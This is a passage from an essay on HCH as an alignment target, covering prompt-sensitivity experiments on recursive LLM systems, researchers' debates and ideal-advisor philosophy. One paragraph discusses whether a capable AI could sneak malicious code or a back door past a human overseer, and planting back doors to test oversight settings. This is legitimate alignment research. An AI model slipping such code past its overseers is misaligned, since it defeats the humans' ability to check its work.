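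Further calls helped more when nearly every line mattered. In OOLONG, the system has to classify the entries in a long list and count or compare the results, and in OOLONG-Pairs it has to consider pairs of entries. CodeQA asks about large collections of computer code. Zhang and colleagues varied how many levels of calls the system could use:

| Levels of further calls | GPT-5, OOLONG | GPT-5, OOLONG-Pairs | Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | Qwen3-Coder, CodeQA |
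|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.0 | 43.9 | 43.5 | 66.0 |
| 1 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 48.0 | 56.0 |
| 2 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 26.0 | 54.0 |
| 3 | 58.0 | 76.0 | 32.0 | 44.0 |

The tests are small (OOLONG-Pairs has only 20 questions), so small differences mean little. But deeper trees clearly helped GPT-5 on the pairs and hurt Qwen3-Coder on the code. Zhang and colleagues attribute the losses to programming errors, which Qwen3-Coder makes often and which spread when every subcall also has to write code. (The GPT-5 system isn't quite a tree of copies, because it sends its subcalls to the smaller GPT-5-mini.)

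Advice on how to split a problem also had a large effect. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 alone solved 38.7%, and the recursive system built on it solved 50.6%. With hints in the prompt about how to break problems down, the same system solved 65.6%. On the mathematics problems, GPT-5.2 alone solved 26.0%, while the recursive system solved only 5.6% without hints and 32.0% with them.

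A manual that works for one h may need changes for another, and even a single sentence can matter. Zhang and colleagues wrote their prompt for GPT-5 and found that Qwen3-Coder, given the same prompt, made thousands of subcalls on basic tasks, so they added a line warning it not to make too many.

Better instructions for each worker don't always make a better team. *MAS-PromptBench* (Bai and Shi, 2026) studied teams of models that pass messages to each other, each with its own role and prompt. Bai and Shi kept the teams fixed and let an automatic method rewrite the prompts, one model at a time, using feedback from the results. The method improved a single model on all five tasks they compared. With teams, the results ranged from a gain of 24 points to a loss of 16, although the average was positive on seven of nine tasks. The method worked better when messages had a fixed structure, and improvement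 became harder as the teams grew. Alice's team would face the same problem if it tested its manual on one Bob and then gave it to a tree of Bobs.

### Changing the reasoning budget

More thinking usually makes recent models more accurate, though it can't add much on an easy test. When Ku turned off the thinking phase, GPT-5's score on the 1,037 law school questions fell from 98.8% to 95.5%, and Claude Opus 4's from 97.9% to 95.4%. For GPT-5, thinking turned 38 wrong answers into right ones and three right answers into wrong ones. Claude's gain came almost entirely from logical reasoning questions. Thinking made almost no difference on reading comprehension.

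An answer can also move one way and then back as the budget grows. If a report says that some patients regretted the operation, most readers infer that not all of them did, although the sentence would be literally true if they all had. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) measured how often Qwen3 models made this inference. They made it 37 points more often with 128 tokens of thinking than with none, and 22 points less often with 1,024 tokens. Neither reading is clearly a mistake. If Hugh's copies behaved like this, a designer couldn't assume that a small increase in t would move the answer towards the one Hugh would give after a long time.

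A limit sets only the maximum amount of thinking. Evans and colleagues' volunteers could stop early, and so can a model. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that Qwen3.5-27B used about 8,000 tokens of reasoning on mathematics problems, but under 3,800 when the input was long. Adding background to a subquestion in a tree may therefore change how long a copy thinks about it, even if t stays the same.

### How much of this applies to Hugh

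The experiments with recursive systems and teams confirm that a real tree's output can depend heavily on its settings. Hints in a prompt changed GPT-5.2's mathematics score severalfold, so the effect isn't limited to contrived rules like "repeat what the oracle says".

The sizes of the effects in language models don't carry over to people. A few typos lowered Claude Opus 4.5's performance more than a full paraphrase did, but Bob would read the same text without difficulty. People have their own weaknesses, such as responding differently to the same outcome when it is described in lives saved rather than deaths. A model's success on a paraphrase test is no evidence about whether Hugh would pass, so somebody has to test people to find out.

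The shrinking effects of wording on exam answers are also weak evidence about value questions. As models improve, their answers to an exam question converge on the correct one, whatever the wording. If nothing independent of Hugh's judgment makes surgery the right choice, greater ability needn't make his answers converge.

Designers could train a model to give stable answers, but those answers may still be poor. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports a model that changed its verdict on 14.3% of ambiguous moral dilemmas when the options appeared in reverse order. Training it to argue about moral questions reduced this to 6.6%. But when the same conflict was told from each side, the trained model still sided with the narrator both times in 44.0% of cases, compared with 45.3% before training. Putting a few arbitrary examples in the original model's prompt cut the verdict changes to 4.3%,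 but slightly increased siding with the narrator, to 48.8%. Carefully chosen examples reduced the two rates to 2.1% and 26.8%, but someone had to decide what made an example good.

The experiments closest to HCH in structure used questions with known answers, while the moral experiments gave each dilemma to a single model that did not consult copies of itself. A more relevant experiment would give questions like Hugh's to a tree of model copies, change one setting at a time, and repeat each version often enough to separate the effect of the setting from chance.

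## Whether the dependence disqualifies HCH as a target

People want different things from HCH, so its dependence on settings can make it unsuitable for one purpose and hardly matter for another. Adam Shimi, an AI alignment researcher, describes three readings of HCH: a philosophical abstraction of enlightened judgment, an intermediary alignment scheme, and a model of computation. He thinks some arguments about HCH seem to conflict only because they are based on different readings.

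### Three readings

As a philosophical abstraction, HCH makes precise the vague idea of somebody's enlightened judgment, or what they would think on reflection. Shimi points out that we can't test it as we would a theory of lightning, because nobody has an enlightened judgment to compare it with. We have only intuitions, such as that the judgment should draw on many perspectives and shouldn't change without new information. HCH does well on the first count, since copies can look at a question from as many sides as Hugh likes. But dependence on wording is a serious defect on this reading, because HCH's answer could go from yes to no when a copy writes "5% dissatisfied" instead of "95% satisfied", which adds no new information about the surgery.

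Shimi's own standard is a little less strict. He wants the abstraction that is most useful for aligning a question-answering system, and doesn't assume there is one true abstraction. HCH could meet that standard if it were reliable in all but close cases.

As an alignment scheme, HCH is somewhere between an ideal and a design. Shimi compares it with coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. That proposal doesn't say how to build such an AI, whereas HCH gives designers a structure to approximate. Researchers who read HCH this way assume that it gives the answers we want, and ask whether anyone can build something close to it with reasonable resources. They need only one good combination of settings. If another combination would give different but equally good advice, they can pick either without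 showing that the other is wrong, much as a country can choose which side of the road to drive on.

When HCH is treated as a model of computation, some fixed computing ability replaces the human. Hubinger's complexity results apply to HCH in this sense, because they assume that the human's procedure is fixed in advance.

However, even a formal guarantee about HCH may depend on the human. Abram Demski compared HCH with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Logical induction has consistency guarantees that HCH lacks by default. Demski wondered whether HCH would gain similar guarantees if the human eventually noticed and corrected every Dutch book that a computer could efficiently find. A Dutch book is a set of trades that someone would accept individually but that together are certain to lose them money. Suppose Hugh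 would pay $3,000 for the operation described as "95% satisfied" but would sell it for $2,000 described as "5% dissatisfied". A trader could sell it to him under the first description, buy it back under the second and keep $1,000. So the guarantee would require Hugh to overcome his framing effects, and whether he could do so depends on human psychology.

### Thinking for a long time

John Wentworth, commenting on a post by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, asked where people had got the idea that HCH would bring the same benefits as a human thinking for a long time. He saw no reason to expect it.

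Cotra replied with the example of buying a house. She might live in any of hundreds of cities, each with dozens of neighbourhoods, and each neighbourhood has dozens of features that matter, such as safety and price. She would examine them one after another if she had enough time, but with many clones she could send one to check each feature of each neighbourhood, have others form an overall view of each neighbourhood, and then compare the neighbourhoods in pairs until one was left. Wentworth observed that this assumes the problem splits into parts, and Cotra agreed.

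Christiano said the comparison was what he had in mind, if all goes well, but that nobody knows whether it will. He said it also isn't clear what "a human thinking 10,000 years" means, and that HCH is a way to make the phrase concrete. In his view, neither HCH nor letting somebody live for 10,000 years would automatically keep the thinker's values sound, though people tend to presume that the long thinker's values would stay that way.

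Rohin Shah thought the comparison didn't need to be literally true, because the argument for safety needs only something like the claim that a large team of non-expert copies could together be "as capable as an expert". Wentworth found this wording more sensible because the older phrase suggested a structural similarity that doesn't exist, and Shah agreed.

Shah's version is easier to defend, but it gives up a reason to treat the answer as Hugh's own, which the abstraction reading needs. An eye surgeon knows far more about the operation than Hugh does, but the surgeon's decision isn't Hugh's considered judgment. There would be some reason to call a conclusion Hugh's own if he reached it after reflecting for a very long time, but there is none when a tree merely performs like an expert and two manuals lead it to different answers. Wentworth makes a related point elsewhere when he says that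 a simulated long reflection is special because it does as well as we would have done anyway, and that anyone who departs from it therefore has to show that the departure won't lead to worse questions or missed problems.

However, long reflection also depends on its settings. Hugh's views after 10,000 years might depend on which books he read first and whom he talked to. Dependence on settings therefore doesn't make HCH worse than long reflection, its most obvious rival, and HCH at least requires someone to write the settings down.

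### Finding one good setting

Even if designers need only one good group of settings, they still have to find it, and Yudkowsky doubted that anyone had. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, he complains of "a lot of free variables" and says that Christiano's answers to one objection seemed likely to make other difficulties worse. He could not see a consistent way to set all the variables so that the whole scheme worked. A setting that solves one problem can indeed create another. For example, ten-word messages protect copies from persuasive arguments but are too short to report a clinical trial.

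Wentworth made a similar complaint to Joe Collman. If the answer to every problem with HCH is that the humans can deal with it, he said, then HCH depends on a giant unstated list of things the humans must do, and we need that list in advance. Collman replied that of course there is such a list, which is why the scheme includes a human. If we could write the whole list down, he said, we probably wouldn't need the human. He imagined H as a hand-picked team with good tools, and was "pretty confident" that the team would find what was missing, given a couple of weeks and access to its own HCH.

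Wentworth answered that access to HCH wouldn't help, because people watching it work can't tell whether it is asking the right questions unless they already know what those questions are. This seems too strong for questions of fact. A team could wait for a larger trial and find that one manual leads copies to underestimate complication rates. But Wentworth's point holds if two manuals lead copies to the same rates and to different views on how much risk is acceptable, because no trial will show which manual is better.

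In 2023 Wei Dai asked whether any human would be good enough. He was replying to Christiano in the comments on *Introducing Superalignment*, which was about OpenAI's new project to build an automated alignment researcher. Christiano had said that the argument for safety made by Jan Leike, who helped lead the project, "doesn't depend on goodness of HCH", unlike the argument for his own approach, iterated amplification. Dai asked for positive arguments that HCH is good, and asked how Christiano would finish a future historian's sentence explaining why HCH had been a good target even though human reasoning is apparently very unreliable.

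Dai mentioned that nearly everyone is overconfident about all kinds of topics, including morality, and that most professional decision theorists are apparently "two-boxers" on Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to also take an open box containing a thousand dollars. Two-boxers take both boxes because their choice can't change what is already in the closed one, while one-boxers take only the closed box because people who do that nearly always get the million.

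Dai evidently thinks the two-boxers are wrong. If he is right, most of these experts are still wrong after decades of thought and argument, so it is hard to see why more copies of one of them would help. But a two-boxer could make the same complaint about one-boxers. An HCH built on either kind of expert might defend its own view skilfully, and nothing at the bottom of the tree would show which view is right, as checkmate does in chess.

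Christiano did not answer these questions in the thread. But his earlier remark means that hopes for automating alignment research needn't rest on HCH. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike describes a more modest goal, which is to align a system that can make more progress on alignment than people can. When Dai asked what the approach relied on instead, Leike said we need to understand whether a smart AI could sneak something malicious, such as a piece of code, past a motivated human helped by a similarly smart AI.

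That human also has instructions and a time limit, so the settings still affect how well the check works. But the code either contains a back door or doesn't, and researchers can plant back doors on purpose to see which settings catch them. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that the hope of automating the field depends on whether people can evaluate the work, and that evaluation is hardest for conceptual research. The question of whether HCH is a good target belongs to conceptual research.

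### Ideal advisors

Philosophers were arguing about a similar dependence before HCH existed. Suppose someone wants to drink a glass of bleach that she believes is water. Drinking it is clearly not good for her, so perhaps her good is what she would want if she were fully informed. But a fully informed version of her would not want to look up when a film starts, because she would already know. Several philosophers therefore say that something is good for a person if a fully informed version of her would want her actual self to pursue it. Rosati (1995) calls these "Ideal Advisor" accounts.

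David Sobel attacked these accounts in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). He argued that to compare two lives, the advisor would have to know what each is like from the inside, and some experiences make others impossible. For example, someone who has had many kisses can no longer find out what a different first kiss would have been like. Having the advisor forget each life before living the next, then get all the memories back at the end, might not solve this, because remembering a life after living a hundred others might be very unlike living it. The advisor's views would also change over time, so there would be many advisors who disagreed.

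HCH avoids part of this problem because each copy starts fresh. One can imagine ten more years with glasses and another can imagine life after the surgery, without either influencing the other. But another copy has to compare their reports. He reads them in some order, in words that other copies chose, and he hasn't imagined either life himself. The problem of disagreeing advisors also returns, because every choice of person, manual, time limit and message form gives another version of Hugh's judgment.

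Rosati objected that the advisor may be too unlike the person. In a review, Norlin (1995) illustrates this with someone who freely points out her friends' faults. Her advisor needs empathy to understand how her friends feel, and may then want her to stop. If she has no empathy herself, she may not care what such an advisor wants. Norlin notes that this argument affects only accounts in which the advisor knows everything. Rosati might accept an account in which "full information" meant everything the person is capable of knowing.

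HCH is closer to what Norlin describes, since every copy has Hugh's feelings and limits. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's claim that the limitations removed by full information "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". HCH keeps those limitations, which is an advantage over an advisor who knows everything. But we then have to decide how tight to make them, and for a limit like 15 minutes per question there is no obvious right amount.

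Another question is why anyone should idealise at all. The philosopher David Enoch compares idealising to checking the time. We replace a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, a new battery would be pointless. Similarly, if Hugh's considered judgment is defined as HCH's answer, it is unclear what could make one manual better than another.

Sobel (2009) defends idealising against Enoch in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, although he had criticised full-information accounts himself. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, a careful tester would clean her palate between samples and vary their order, so that a lingering taste, such as toothpaste, doesn't affect the result. The tester needs no prior view about which flavour should win. These precautions give her an accurate idea of each flavour, and Sobel says a desire based on a false idea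 of an option isn't really a desire for that option.

This is a good reason to prefer some settings to others. Hugh should have the usual complication rates and enough time to read them, because otherwise his answer rests on a false picture of the surgery. But Sobel's reason doesn't favor either of two settings that give Hugh an equally accurate picture. If he knows all the figures and still says yes under one manual and no under another, neither answer rests on a mistake about the surgery.

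One way out is to treat idealisation as a method for finding out what is good for someone rather than a definition of it, as Luke Muehlhauser and crazy88 do with coherent extrapolated volition. They say a definition of value has to give a clear and plausible answer in every case, while a method can be useful if it is accurate enough. They suggest simulating many versions of a person, which start from different times and develop in different ways, and letting them vote and trade in a kind of parliament. They think this avoids most of Sobel's objections to an ideal advisor, though perhaps only as a way of learning what someone values. In *Against utilitarianism*, a reconstruction of Sobel's argument, gwern likewise concludes that the argument fails if the advisor is allowed to make mistakes.

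The same argument would defend HCH as a scheme but not as a definition, because an answer from HCH can be a mistake only if something other than HCH determines the right answer.

Carlsmith has explored what happens if nothing else determines it. He imagines a novel that turns many of its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. He thinks of the book as brainwashing, but after reading it he would think it had opened his eyes. Full information doesn't settle whether his ideal self should read it, since he can already know exactly what the book would do to him. Reading things in a different order might also lead to a different ideal self. Carlsmith considers using the person's present attitudes to choose between the procedures, but those attitudes may conflict or be mistaken about the procedures. If the procedures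 diverge, there may be no further fact about which is right. Carlsmith suspects that the person then has to choose, and that the choice partly creates his values instead of revealing them.

He thinks idealising can still be useful. Hardly any of his possible ideal selves would want to eat as many bricks as possible, however much they disagree about other things. He can treat them as advisors and decide how far to trust each.

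### Letting HCH choose its own settings

If a person has to choose, it is natural to let HCH help him do it. Fix a list of candidate settings and the exact wording of the question "Which of these settings should HCH use?" For each candidate s, let C(s) be the setting that HCH recommends when it runs with s. Call s self-endorsing if

C(s) = s.

The proposal is to use a setting that endorses itself. This is a further condition for choosing among settings, and the equation J = R(J) still defines the answers under a given setting.

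The condition rules out some settings. Copies with 90 seconds each may have just enough time to realise that they need longer, and recommend 15 minutes. If copies with 15 minutes recommend an hour, the 15-minute setting fails too. This continues with longer times unless the comparison includes the cost of training examples, or Christiano's threshold exists and copies above it see no need for more time.

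Now suppose the candidates differ only in their manuals. One, the average manual, tells copies to weigh each outcome by its probability. The other, the worst-case manual, tells them to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Both trees agree on the facts about laser eye surgery. To invent some figures, of 1,000 patients, 995 gain 10 points of well-being compared with keeping their glasses, and five suffer permanent damage to their sight and lose 400 points. The average gain is

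(995 × 10 − 5 × 400) / 1,000 = 7.95 points.

So the average manual recommends surgery, and the worst-case manual, which compares a loss of 400 with a loss of nothing, recommends glasses.

We can then ask each tree which manual future trees should follow when they advise people like Hugh. The copies using the average manual work out that patients gain 7.95 points on average if trees follow it, and nothing if trees follow the other, so they recommend the average manual. The copies using the worst-case manual see that somebody could lose 400 points if trees follow the average manual, while nobody loses anything if trees follow the worst-case one, so they recommend the worst-case manual. Both manuals are self-endorsing and neither tree has made a mistake by its own standard, so their answers don't settle what Hugh should do about his eyes.

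With two manuals, there are four patterns of recommendation. In two of them, both trees recommend the same manual, and only that manual meets the condition. If each tree recommends the other's manual, neither manual meets it. If each tree recommends its own, as here, both do, and repeating the process doesn't help, because a series of trees that starts with either manual keeps it.

A compromise between the two manuals has the same problem. A manual that gives weight w to the worst outcome and 1 − w to the average favours surgery if w is below about 2% and glasses if w is above that. Suppose a tree rates manuals by scoring their advice on each decision, using the standard its own manual gave it. Its own manual always picks the option that scores highest by that standard, so other manuals can tie with it but not beat it. Every w from 0 to 1 therefore passes the test.

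Carlsmith thinks this sort of self-approval is too easy to get. He says that someone who could brainwash him into wanting nothing but paperclips could probably also make him approve of the brainwashing afterwards. He compares asking an idealised self to choose the method of idealisation to saying that the best voting procedure is the one that the best voting procedure would choose. Adding more copies to check the choice doesn't settle it either, since he can always ask why there should be ten checkers and not a hundred. People outside the tree could choose between the two manuals, but then the reason for using that manual is that they chose it, as with the first draft of any manual.

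### Agreement across settings

Hugh could also run HCH with several reasonable settings and see whether the answers agree. With two options for each of five settings, he would need 32 trees. If all 32 answer yes to surgery, he can act without deciding which of those settings is right. This agreement is a stronger result than self-endorsement because it concerns the answers to the question he actually asked.

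Agreement among the trees wouldn't show that surgery is the right choice. If every tree contains Hugh, they may agree only because of a habit of his that none of the settings corrects. For example, thirty-two trees built on two-boxers could all recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Hugh should learn most from agreement between settings that he expected to favor different answers, such as the average and worst-case manuals.

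Somebody also has to decide which settings are reasonable. If a designer leaves out every manual that recommends glasses, the remaining manuals will agree. A longer list makes agreement more impressive but less common, since an extra setting can break unanimity but never create it. People whose values are unsettled may be glad to follow whatever most procedures agree on. A reader argued in a comment on Carlsmith's essay that somebody with firm convictions has more to lose, because the procedures might agree on something that person thinks is worth fighting against.

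Disagreement between trees is also informative if Hugh can trace its cause. Two trees may differ because only one had time to discover that a trial had been retracted, and he can then correct the other. If they differ only in how they weigh risk, he has found a question that his values, as HCH represents them, don't settle. In the discussion of gwern's reconstruction, torekp suggested accepting such gaps. If some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, we can call the two lives incomparable, much as a good definition of baldness leaves some heads neither bald nor not bald.

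HCH could then give an answer only when all the listed settings agree and otherwise report that the question is open. Taking the majority view would leave fewer questions open, but it can produce contradictions. Suppose Hugh should have the surgery if it is both safe enough and worth the money:

| Tree | Safe enough? | Worth the money? | Have surgery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
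| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each tree is consistent, but the majority answers are that the surgery passes both tests and that Hugh shouldn't have it. Answers that all the trees agree on can't conflict like this if each tree is consistent.

The unanimous version is more plausible as a definition than any single setting, because it doesn't let an arbitrary choice of manual determine what counts as Hugh's view. It is less useful as a training target, since an AI system still has to do something when the trees disagree. In the surgery case, the system could return the question to Hugh and explain why the trees disagree, but that works only when he has time to answer and the choice is his.
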